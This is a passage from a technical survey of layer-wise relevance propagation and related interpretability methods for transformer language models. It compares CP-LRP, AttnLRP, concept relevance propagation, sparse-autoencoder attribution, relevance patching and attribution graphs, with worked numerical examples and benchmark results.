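A linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $w_{ij}$ are weights and $b_j$ is a constant called a bias. The basic rule divides the relevance of each output in proportion to what each input contributed to it:

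$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

An input that supplied 3 of the 4 units in $z_j$ receives three-quarters of $R_j$. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, then $z_j$ is 0.1, and an output relevance of 1 turns into 50 for one input and −49 for the other. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator:

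$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two inputs receive 25 and −24.5. These values are smaller, but they add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. In practice $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than the outputs it stabilizes. A function with one input and one output, such as the ReLU, passes its relevance back unchanged.

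### A two-layer example

Suppose a tiny network represents each of three tokens by one number: "webs" is 2, "legs" is 1 and "animal" is 1. It has two hidden units and no biases.

$$A = 2 \times \text{webs} + \text{legs} - \text{animal} = 4, \qquad B = \text{legs} + \text{animal} = 2$$

Both units are positive, so a ReLU leaves them unchanged. The logit for "eight" is $2A - B = 8 - 2 = 6$. Relevance propagation works backwards from this logit. It first assigns $A$ and $B$ their terms in the logit, 8 and −2, and then divides each unit's relevance among the tokens.

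| Token | Through A | Through B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| webs | 4/4 × 8 = 8 | 0 | 8 |
| legs | 1/4 × 8 = 2 | 1/2 × (−2) = −1 | 1 |
| animal | −1/4 × 8 = −2 | 1/2 × (−2) = −1 | −3 |
| Total | 8 | −2 | 6 |

The total is 6 at every stage. "Webs" pushed the logit up and "animal" pushed it down, so the relevance of "webs" can be larger than the logit. In this example, the relevance values also match the effect of setting a token to zero. Without "webs", $A$ falls to 0 and the logit falls from 6 to −2, a drop of 8. This match is only guaranteed in a linear network. In a transformer, relevance and the effect of removing a token can differ widely.

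### What goes wrong in a transformer

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to attention and layer normalization by studying a simpler method, Gradient × Input. This method multiplies each input by its gradient, which is how fast the score changes as that input changes. It gives the same result as the basic LRP rule in a linear layer, but it breaks conservation in attention and layer normalization.

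Layer normalization rescales a vector so that its values have a standard spread. Doubling the whole vector hardly changes the result, so the gradient shows almost no effect and almost no relevance gets through. Ali and colleagues derived the share that survives:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\text{Var}(x) + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, about one-millionth survives. Their remedy is to treat the number that the layer divides by as a constant, which turns the layer into a linear one. Achtibat and colleagues do the same.

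The two groups handle attention differently. An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight, and both factors depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 6, the product is 3. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor as though the other were fixed gives each factor 3, which doubles the total to 6. Ali and colleagues hold the attention weight constant and give all 3 to the value, a method often called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Its drawback is that a token receives no relevance for changing the attention weights, so if "legs" mattered only because it made a head attend to "webs", the heatmap would not show it.

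AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives 1.5 to each factor. The weight's half then has to go back through the softmax, which turns raw attention scores $a_i$ into weights $s_i$ that add up to 1. The rule for this step is

$$R(a_i) = a_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big)$$

For two tokens with raw scores of 1 and 0, the softmax weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 4 and the second has none, the first raw score receives $1 \times (4 - 0.73 \times 4) = 1.08$, and the second receives nothing. The other 2.92 disappears from the heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because a softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when every raw score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the input.

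Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance, so they assigned some relevance to raw scores of zero and then divided by that zero in the next backward step. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such methods on LLaMA 2-7B, relevance values reached about $10^{15}$, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

The MLPs in LLaMA 2 raise the same problem as attention because they multiply two vectors, one of which gates the other. Ali and colleagues didn't discuss gated MLPs, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by holding the gate constant.

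| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Hold the divisor constant | Same |
| Attention weight × value | All relevance to the value | Half to each |
| Softmax in attention | No relevance enters | Pass some back, lose the rest |
| Gated MLP | Hold the gate constant | Half to each factor |

Neither method requires much code. Ali and colleagues noticed that their rules amount to running Gradient × Input after telling the software to treat certain quantities as constants, which in the PyTorch library is a call to a function named "detach". Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, showed that AttnLRP can work the same way. For a product $z_a z_b$, the code computes

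$$\hat z = \tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b + \big[\tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

This leaves the model's output unchanged but halves the gradient, so each factor receives half of the relevance. This version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software and needs no $\varepsilon$ because it never divides by $z_j$.

### Which version is more accurate

Achtibat and colleagues found a large advantage for AttnLRP in models with many products and softmaxes. They gave models a passage and a question about it, and checked whether the token with the highest relevance lay inside the correct answer. On Mixtral, which also uses a softmax to route each token to specialised MLPs, CP-LRP succeeded 50% of the time. Using the AttnLRP rules for attention raised this to 70%, adding them for the gated MLPs raised it to 78%, and adding them for the routing raised it to 96%. On Flan-T5-XL, where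 only the attention rules made a difference, accuracy rose less, from about 90% to 94%. The test assumes that a model relies on the words of the answer to find it, which is plausible but may not hold for every question.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. It compared each token's relevance with the change in BERT's output when that token was removed from a movie review. BERT is an older model that reads text on both sides of a word. On both sets of reviews, relevance from CP-LRP correlated more strongly with these changes than relevance from AttnLRP did. Holding attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers. The paper suggests that the softmax rule fails when raw attention scores are large but similar, because the weights then look almost uniform and the gradient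 is a poor guide to what would happen if a token were removed.

They also found that splitting products equally makes the relevance scores depend on the order of multiplication. Consider $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the first split gives 12 to the factor 4 and 12 to the pair, so the three factors end up with 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any factor to zero would still lower the result by 24. Two programs that run the same model could therefore produce different heatmaps if they group their multiplications differently. The researchers confirmed the effect in small networks with simplified attention that has no softmax, and they suspect that it also affects standard attention.

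### A test where grammar supplies the answer

We usually don't know which tokens a model relied on, so we have no correct answer to check a heatmap against. Arras and colleagues got around this by using subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to be plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. If the model predicts "are" correctly, a good heatmap should highlight "keys".

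Their benchmark contains about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences. Each has between one and four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, so a model can't succeed reliably by matching the verb to the nearest noun. A grammar parser identified the subject. The researchers explained the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. They scored only sentences where the model had chosen the correct form, which the models did 92% to 97% of the time.

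The comparison covered five methods: CP-LRP (which Arras and colleagues simply call LRP), AttnLRP, ALTI-Logit, the size of the gradient at each token, and Gradient × Input. Like the two LRP methods, ALTI-Logit is a decomposition method. It starts from the direct contributions that attention and MLP layers make to the logit, then traces only the attention contributions back to input tokens.

The first number in each table cell is the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance. The second is the percentage of all positive relevance assigned to the subject.

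| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 / 34.2 | 88.5 / 40.2 | 69.0 / 28.8 | 61.4 / 26.6 |
| CP-LRP | 68.8 / 20.8 | 56.0 / 18.7 | 73.8 / 36.7 | 82.3 / 40.7 | 69.0 / 22.1 | 74.7 / 24.1 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 / 26.0 | 64.1 / 22.4 | 70.5 / 31.8 | 77.9 / 35.1 | 88.4 / 38.7 | 88.5 / 36.4 |
| Gradient size | 77.5 / 24.5 | 55.5 / 17.7 | 59.2 / 25.5 | 57.9 / 26.5 | 28.3 / 15.1 | 27.5 / 14.3 |
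| Gradient × Input | 29.2 / 9.5 | 21.2 / 7.7 | 26.2 / 15.2 | 32.1 / 19.8 | 36.5 / 18.3 | 37.7 / 19.2 |
| Random values | 8.0 / 4.0 | 8.0 / 4.0 | 27.7 / 15.1 | 27.7 / 15.1 | 24.1 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 12.7 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models, while ALTI-Logit ranked the subject highest on GPT-2. Another measure, based on the subject's rank, ordered the methods similarly. On BERT base, the size of the gradient narrowly beat AttnLRP (0.718 to 0.705), and on BERT large it beat CP-LRP. On GPT-2, Gradient × Input was hardly better than random values, so the special rules for transformers matter.

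Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the best method depended on the model family, since the models have mostly similar components. A good score on Llama is therefore weak evidence about which rules to use on another model. On BERT base, AttnLRP did better on the grammar test, but You and colleagues found that CP-LRP came closer to the effects of removing tokens. The tasks differed, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but neither test alone is enough to choose between the methods.

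The second number in each cell is also low. Even in the best case, about 59% of the positive relevance fell on words other than the subject. Some of this may be correct, because a model could also use clues such as "these" or "many" before the noun, and the answer key records only what grammar requires. The sign of the relevance also did little to identify the subject. When the researchers treated positive tokens as subjects and all others as non-subjects, Gradient × Input did best, with 50% to 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for random values.

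Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can affect scores as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the key raised ALTI-Logit's ranking score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

### Relevance for word order

Attention alone does not encode word order, so models have to add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods gave this information no relevance of its own. Their method, PA-LRP, builds on AttnLRP and treats each input as a token together with its position.

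GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's starting vector, and the epsilon rule can divide relevance between the two. If the token contributes 3 and the position contributes 1, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 and 2. Llama models instead use rotary encoding, which in every layer rotates the vectors that determine the attention weights by an angle that depends on the token's position. PA-LRP treats the rotation as one factor in a product, gives it half of the incoming relevance, and keeps a separate total for each layer. CP-LRP can't use this rule because it sends no relevance to the attention weights.

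The gains over AttnLRP were modest. In token-removal tests on Llama 3 8B, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. Position relevance alone reached 0.374 on multiple-choice questions, so it seems to carry useful information.

However, some of the improvement may come from how PA-LRP produces its final heatmap, which sums only positive relevance over layers. On movie reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 0.779 and PA-LRP scored 0.796, but PA-LRP fell to 0.759 without this summing method. Because negative values are dropped, the heatmap also no longer adds up to the model's score and can't show which tokens counted against the output.

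### Applying LRP to any network

Most LRP software has rules for whole components, such as an attention layer, so a new architecture needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead gives rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its program, DynamicLRP, follows the computation graph, the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for calculating gradients.

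The main difficulty is that this record doesn't contain everything LRP needs. For $c = a + b$, the gradient with respect to each input is always 1, so the software doesn't need to store $a$ and $b$. But LRP needs their values to divide the relevance of $c$ between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder called a promise and continues backwards until it reaches an operation that did store its values. It uses those to recalculate $a$ and $b$, then completes the delayed step.

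With rules for 47 kinds of operation, the program could handle 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, or 99.92%. The models included Llama 3.2, the speech recogniser Whisper and Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. But a rule can cover an operation and still give misleading relevance scores. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias describe a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the inputs' absolute values. If $a = 5$ and $b = -2$, the basic rule divides a relevance of 3 into 5 and −2, while theirs gives about 2.1 and 0.9, so $b$ appears to have raised the sum when it lowered it.

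On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's score in a test that masks parts of the image. It was about 60% faster but used about two-thirds more memory. But for that test, the researchers chose settings to suit the model and sent no relevance through the softmax. DynamicLRP removes the need to write code for each architecture, but users still have to decide which rules give accurate explanations.

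*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) applies a similar approach to image transformers, using rules for four types of operation. It also shows that when software has no suitable rule and falls back on ordinary gradients, the total relevance can be wrong. It dropped to exactly zero in some networks and grew several times too large in others. The heatmaps could still highlight the right object, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest point. Inspecting the heatmap by eye would therefore miss the error, so it is worth also comparing the total relevance with the model's score.

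### What a heatmap can leave out

The tokens' relevance can sum to less than the output score even when the software is correct, because biases also receive relevance. Suppose hidden unit $A$ in the two-layer example has a bias of 4, which raises its activation from 4 to 8 and the logit from 6 to 14. Each token receives the same relevance as before, for a total of 6, and the bias receives the other 8. The heatmap looks identical, although it now accounts for less than half of the logit.

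Some researchers deliberately leave the bias out of the heatmap, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) does on the grounds that it carries no information about the particular input. That is reasonable for comparing tokens, but a reader should still know how much of the score the tokens account for. To distinguish the effect of biases from programming errors, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the model's biases to zero and checking that the relevance then adds up to the logit. Even with zero biases, AttnLRP would lose some relevance in the softmax.

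Relevance can also cancel within a single token. If the logit in the example were $2A - 2B$, "legs" would receive 2 through $A$ and −2 through $B$, for a total of 0. This correctly shows that removing "legs" would leave the logit unchanged. But the network used "legs" both for and against the answer, and someone who saw only the total could easily conclude that it ignored the word. Looking at relevance in the hidden layer, before adding up the paths, would reveal both contributions.

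The heatmap also depends on the score chosen at the start. Suppose the same network computes the logit for "six" as $4B - A$, which gives 4.

| Token | "Eight" | "Six" | "Eight" minus "six" |
|---|---|---|---|
| webs | 8 | −4 | 12 |
| legs | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| animal | −3 | 5 | −8 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

"Legs" supports "eight", but it supports "six" more, so its relevance becomes negative when we explain the difference between the two logits. Both heatmaps are correct. One explains why the logit for "eight" was as high as it was, and the other explains why it was higher than the logit for "six". For most decisions, the difference is the better choice to explain, because adding the same amount to every logit changes each logit but not the probabilities.

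When a model is almost certain of its answer, the probability of "eight" barely responds to small changes in the logits. If propagation started from that probability, the softmax rule would send back almost no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues therefore start from logits.

Even a heatmap without these problems shows only where the relevant information entered the model. A high value for "webs" could mean that the model inferred "spider" or that it had learned to associate webs directly with the number eight.

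## Finding which internal concepts carried the decision

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can help show whether the model inferred "spider", because it assigns relevance to hidden units as it works back to the input tokens. If a researcher knows what concept a unit represents, the unit's relevance estimates how much that concept contributed to the output. In language models, the hard part is finding units that each represent one concept.

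### One heatmap per hidden unit

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, split an LRP heatmap into the parts that flow through different hidden units. They designed concept relevance propagation (CRP) for image classifiers. To use it, a researcher:

1. chooses an output score and runs LRP from it back to a hidden layer;
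2. ranks the units in that layer by relevance and picks one;
3. sets the relevance of every other unit in the layer to zero;
4. continues LRP to the input, which gives a heatmap for the chosen unit;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 for the next unit.

The only change to the basic LRP rule is a mask $m_j$, which is 1 for the chosen unit and 0 for the others:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j$$

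Here $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ contributed to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total of those contributions. The mask affects only the backward pass, so the model's activations and output stay the same. Unlike ablation, CRP therefore doesn't test what the model would do without the unit.

In the two-layer example used to explain LRP, the columns "Through A" and "Through B" are CRP heatmaps for the two hidden units. The values in each column add up to that unit's contribution to the logit of 6, which is 8 for A and −2 for B. A researcher can also add up each unit's heatmap values within one region of an image to see which units mattered there.

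For a photo of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mostly highlighted the head. Using CRP, researchers found separate units for dots, red spots, black eyes and stripes, and the dotted texture on the bird's body contributed most. They named the units by interpreting example images. Masking two layers at once shows how a concept depends on simpler ones. When a network recognised a bee-eater, a unit for "animal on branch" drew its relevance from earlier units for wood and colourful feathers.

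### Choosing examples by relevance

CRP shows which part of the input a unit responded to, but naming the unit requires examples from other inputs. These are usually the inputs where the unit is most active. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the inputs where the unit has the most relevance for a given output, because a unit can be strongly active without helping the model reach its answer. In the two-layer example, unit $A$ has an activation of 4 whichever answer we explain, but its relevance is 8 for "eight" and −4 for "six".

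Four units that all responded to buttons showed the same pattern. Two represented round buttons and counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop". A third represented the layout of a keyboard and had the opposite effect. The fourth had little or no positive relevance for either class, but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Someone who looked only at activations could have concluded that the four units were redundant.

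In another case, a classifier used a watermark to recognise photos of safes. The images that most activated the units involved suggested that they detected white strokes, while the images in which the units were most relevant to the prediction showed that the model used them mainly to detect written characters. One of these units also contributed to classes such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photos often had similar watermarks. But the model used the same unit to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could have harmed legitimate predictions.

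Examples chosen by relevance depend on the LRP rules, whereas activations can be read directly from the model. Relevance-based examples also leave out inputs where the unit is active but unimportant, so they don't show everything the unit responds to. It therefore makes sense to look at examples chosen by activation too.

### Whether the explanations help people

Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions on images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. A separate group of 25 people evaluated each explanation method.

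| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layers | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients, a heatmap from averaged gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw Integrated Gradients did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they reported the highest confidence, about 77%, just above the 76% for CRP. CRP received the lowest rating for clarity, perhaps because it gave people more to take in.

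The advantage in accuracy is large, but only the CRP group saw example images, so the study can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the heatmaps. Participants also knew in advance which flaw to look for, which an auditor usually doesn't.

### What changes in a transformer

In an announcement by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, one of CRP's developers looked forward to applying it to language models such as ChatGPT. The masking carries over easily, since a researcher can mask the units of any layer once LRP has rules for attention and layer normalization. A transformer applies the same neuron at every token, just as an image classifier applies the same filter at every place in an image, so the researcher can keep a neuron's relevance at all tokens or at just one.

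Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each unit represents one concept, though they acknowledge that several filters may share a concept. This assumption is harder to carry over to language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, so a heatmap for one neuron may combine the evidence for several concepts.

In a simple image classifier, all the information passes through every layer, so the heatmaps for one layer's units add up to the whole heatmap. In a transformer, the residual stream lets much of the information bypass any given MLP, so the relevance of that MLP's neurons covers only part of the score. The residual stream carries all the information, but its individual numbers are poor units of analysis because a concept can be a direction across all of them.

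Relevance can still identify important neurons better than activation does. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) used LRP to look for neurons in LLaMA 2-7B that particular languages depend on. They zeroed the outputs of neurons whose relevance was concentrated in a few inputs of one language, and compared this with zeroing the same number of neurons chosen by how often they were active. For Vietnamese, zeroing the relevance-based neurons cut accuracy on a reading test from 37.2% to 22.3%, while zeroing the activation-based ones raised it slightly, to 38.3%.

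But the relevance-based neurons weren't specific to Vietnamese. Removing them also lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2% on an English test and from 34.7% to 28.2% on a Chinese one. The method hardly worked for Chinese, since removing the neurons it chose for that language lowered accuracy on the Chinese test less than removing random neurons did. Accuracy on the Vietnamese test fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four choices, so the model may have lost a general ability to answer questions.

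### Scoring the latents of a sparse autoencoder

The usual remedy for mixed neurons is to divide the score among the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE writes an activation as a sum of its latents' directions $d_k$, each multiplied by its strength $z_k$, plus an offset $b$ and the reconstruction error $e$:

$$h = \sum_k z_k d_k + b + e$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of the output score with respect to $h$, computed either in the ordinary way or with LRP's modified rules. The score for latent $k$ is then

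$$r_k = z_k\,(d_k \cdot g)$$

The error gets its own score, $e \cdot g$. In the SAE example worked by hand, $h$ was $(3, 2, 0.5)$ and the SAE kept "spider" at strength 3 and "legs" at strength 2. Suppose the gradient of the logit for "eight" is $(2, 0.5, 4)$.

| Part of the activation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| Legs | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| Error (the missing "web") | 0.5 × 4 | 2 |
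| Total | | 9 |

The reconstruction error makes up only 1.9% of the activation's squared length but receives 22% of the score, so a small error can hide an important concept. To get a heatmap for the "spider" latent, the researcher would run LRP from its score back through the encoder to the input tokens, as CRP does for an ordinary unit.

### Ranking concepts by their effect on a label

A researcher can also remove each latent and measure the effect, instead of using gradients. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, for seven models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, on four datasets of news articles, film reviews and tweets. They scored each concept by how often removing it changed the predicted label.

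Each concept's rate of label changes was calculated only over sentences where the concept was active, which matters for rare concepts. Suppose one concept is active in 2% of sentences and changes the label in half of those, while another is active in every sentence and changes the label in 3%. Over the whole dataset, the first changes 1% of labels and the second 3%, so the first seems less important. But in a sentence where both are active, the first is far more likely to change the label.

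Their own method, ClassifSAE, trains a TopK SAE together with a small classifier that predicts the model's label from a subset of the latents. This encourages the SAE to put the concepts that matter for the task in that subset. A penalty discourages latents from being active in more than 10% of sentences. The researchers used ClassifSAE, an ordinary TopK SAE and three methods without SAEs to find 20 concepts each. The table shows averages over the seven models. Similarity measures how alike sentences are when they activate the same concept, where 0 is the average for pairs of sentences in the same dataset.

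| Method | Labels changed by removing a concept | Similarity | Sentences where a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| TopK SAE | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

HI-Concept trains its concepts to affect the output, and as expected they had the most influence, but each covered a loose mixture of sentences. ClassifSAE's concepts were more coherent but less influential. This trade-off didn't hold on Llama 3.1 8B, where removing a ClassifSAE concept changed 17.6% of labels and removing a HI-Concept one changed 7.3%. An ordinary SAE nearly matched ClassifSAE on that model, at 16.0%, though its concepts were much less coherent.

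### Using latents to improve a heatmap

SAE latents can also improve a heatmap without appearing in it. The master's thesis *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) builds on TransMM, which produces heatmaps for image transformers by combining attention weights with their gradients. For each patch of an image, Šula multiplied the strengths of the active latents by their gradients, then used the resulting scores to increase or decrease the patch's weight in the attention maps before relevance propagation.

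Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural images, using three measures of how well a heatmap matches the effects of changing the image. Scores improved over plain TransMM for every combination of dataset and measure, by 10.5% to 34.8% on SaCo, 9.7% to 43.0% on Faithfulness Correlation, and 1.8% to 10.8% on Pixel Flipping. The improvement required the product of the latents' strengths and their gradients, since neither was enough alone. A doctor would still have to inspect the latents separately to learn what the model detected in the highlighted areas.

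### Relevance patching

Gradient-based scores only estimate what would happen if a researcher changed a unit. Activation patching measures the effect directly by replacing the unit's activation with its value from a second prompt, but it takes a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each unit's change in activation by the gradient, but the estimates can be badly wrong.

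Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$ that LRP uses to pass relevance back to the unit:

$$\hat c = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \rho$$

Like attribution patching, relevance patching (RelP) takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses LRP rules that hold attention weights constant, as in CP-LRP, and split relevance equally between the two factors in a gated MLP, as in AttnLRP.

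GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's MLPs, shows why this can help. GELU has its lowest point near an input of −0.75, where its output is −0.17 and its slope is zero. Patching the input to 0 raises the output by 0.17, but the gradient predicts no change. LRP uses the ratio of output to input, −0.17 / −0.75 ≈ 0.227, and so predicts a change of 0.75 × 0.227 ≈ 0.17. (The prediction is exact only because the new input is 0.)

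The estimates from attribution patching and RelP were compared with activation patching results on 100 pairs of prompts. In a typical prompt, two people go somewhere, one of them gives an object away, and the model has to name the other as the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on MLP outputs and the residual stream in the other models tested, but its gains for attention outputs were smaller. The test requires a matching second prompt, which is hard to construct for open-ended answers.

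### Building an attribution graph

Scores measure how much each concept contributed but not how one led to another. Attribution graphs add those connections. Researchers usually build them from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use a sparse set of latents to predict an MLP's output from its input, rather than to reconstruct the input. A transcoder therefore approximates the MLP's computation in terms of named concepts.

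To build a graph for a prompt, the researcher runs the model and records the active latents of every layer's transcoder. Each transcoder's prediction is slightly wrong, so the researcher adds an error node containing whatever is missing. The researcher then holds the attention weights and normalization divisors constant, as in LRP. With these fixed, every path from one latent to the next is linear, and the influence of latent $s$ on latent $t$ is

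$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \; d_s^\top J \, e_t$$

where $z_s$ is the strength of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, $J$ is the fixed map that carries this to the later layer, and $e_t$ is the encoder row of $t$. Suppose a "webs" latent has strength 2, attention passes on half of what it writes, and the result matches the encoder row for "spider" at 1.5 per unit. Its influence on "spider" is then 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5. If an "animal" latent adds 0.9 and an error node adds 0.6, "spider" has a strength of 3, and we can't explain a fifth of it.

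The full graph is too large to read, so the last step is to prune the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active latents as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. They also compare per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer's output, with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to all later layers. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave better results even with the same number of parameters, but the difference wasn't dramatic and they need much more memory.

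An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model calculated 57 + 39 but not its general method for addition. It can even be misleading about that method, because the addition graphs contained latents for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table, instead of the helix that other work has found. Sometimes a graph has so many error nodes that a researcher can't trace the important paths. Like CP-LRP, the graphs also leave out what determined the attention weights, though a proposed extension is meant to address this.

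### Are sparse autoencoders necessary?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons can give explanations as short as those from SAEs. They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference remained:

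$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit alone, and 0 when every unit is set to its average value, the faithfulness is 90%. A circuit of about 200 neurons chosen with RelP scores was almost perfectly faithful, and setting those neurons to their average values removed nearly all of the logit difference.

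They attribute earlier, less favourable results for neurons to two choices. One was to count the numbers in an MLP's output as neurons. The nonlinear function acts separately on each number inside the MLP, which favours aligning concepts with individual numbers, but the second matrix then mixes them. Using the numbers before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. The other was to score units with Integrated Gradients. Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents.

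Neurons also avoid the reconstruction error of SAEs, the extra training SAEs require, and the splitting and absorption that this training causes. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found groups of neurons for Texas, for naming a capital and for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

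Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, also found that a few neurons can have large effects. Changing 1 to 64 neurons, here individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, was typically enough to make a model perform a task, such as translating from English to French, without any examples in the prompt. They used gradients modified by LRP to pick the initial neurons. But some of the 16 top-ranked neurons lowered the logit of the correct answer when changed alone, and the best strength for changing one neuron depended on how another was changed. Such a ranking is useful for finding candidates, but each one still needs testing.

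Other results favour SAEs. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 SAE latents accounted for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. They followed the earlier setup that Arora and colleagues criticise, so the choice of neurons may explain some of the difference. The choice of model may also explain some of it, since Llama's gated MLPs might keep concepts more separate.

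*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar advantage in three image transformers. Averaged over circuit sizes, faithfulness was 94.1%, 85.1% and 82.3% with SAE latents, compared with 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4% with neurons. Because these circuits describe the residual stream, the neurons were presumably its individual numbers, which are a weak baseline for the same reason as MLP outputs. But people who didn't know which units they were looking at also rated latents as easier to interpret than neurons in every layer, and that advantage doesn't depend on circuit size.

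The neuron results show that a small set of units with a strong effect on the output can be found without an SAE, at least in the MLPs of recent language models, but not that those units are easy to read. The Dallas circuit had 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. I would start with neurons to find what to change in a model, because they are exact and take little compute to use. The evidence is still better for SAE latents when the goal is to explain a decision to a person.

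### Learning the scores by training

All the methods so far calculate scores from a formula or from separate interventions. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September, instead learn a score for each unit by gradient descent. Each training step uses a pair of prompts with different answers and a randomly chosen budget $k$, the number of units to keep. The method turns the scores $s_i$ into weights between 0 and 1:

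$$\alpha_i = \text{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

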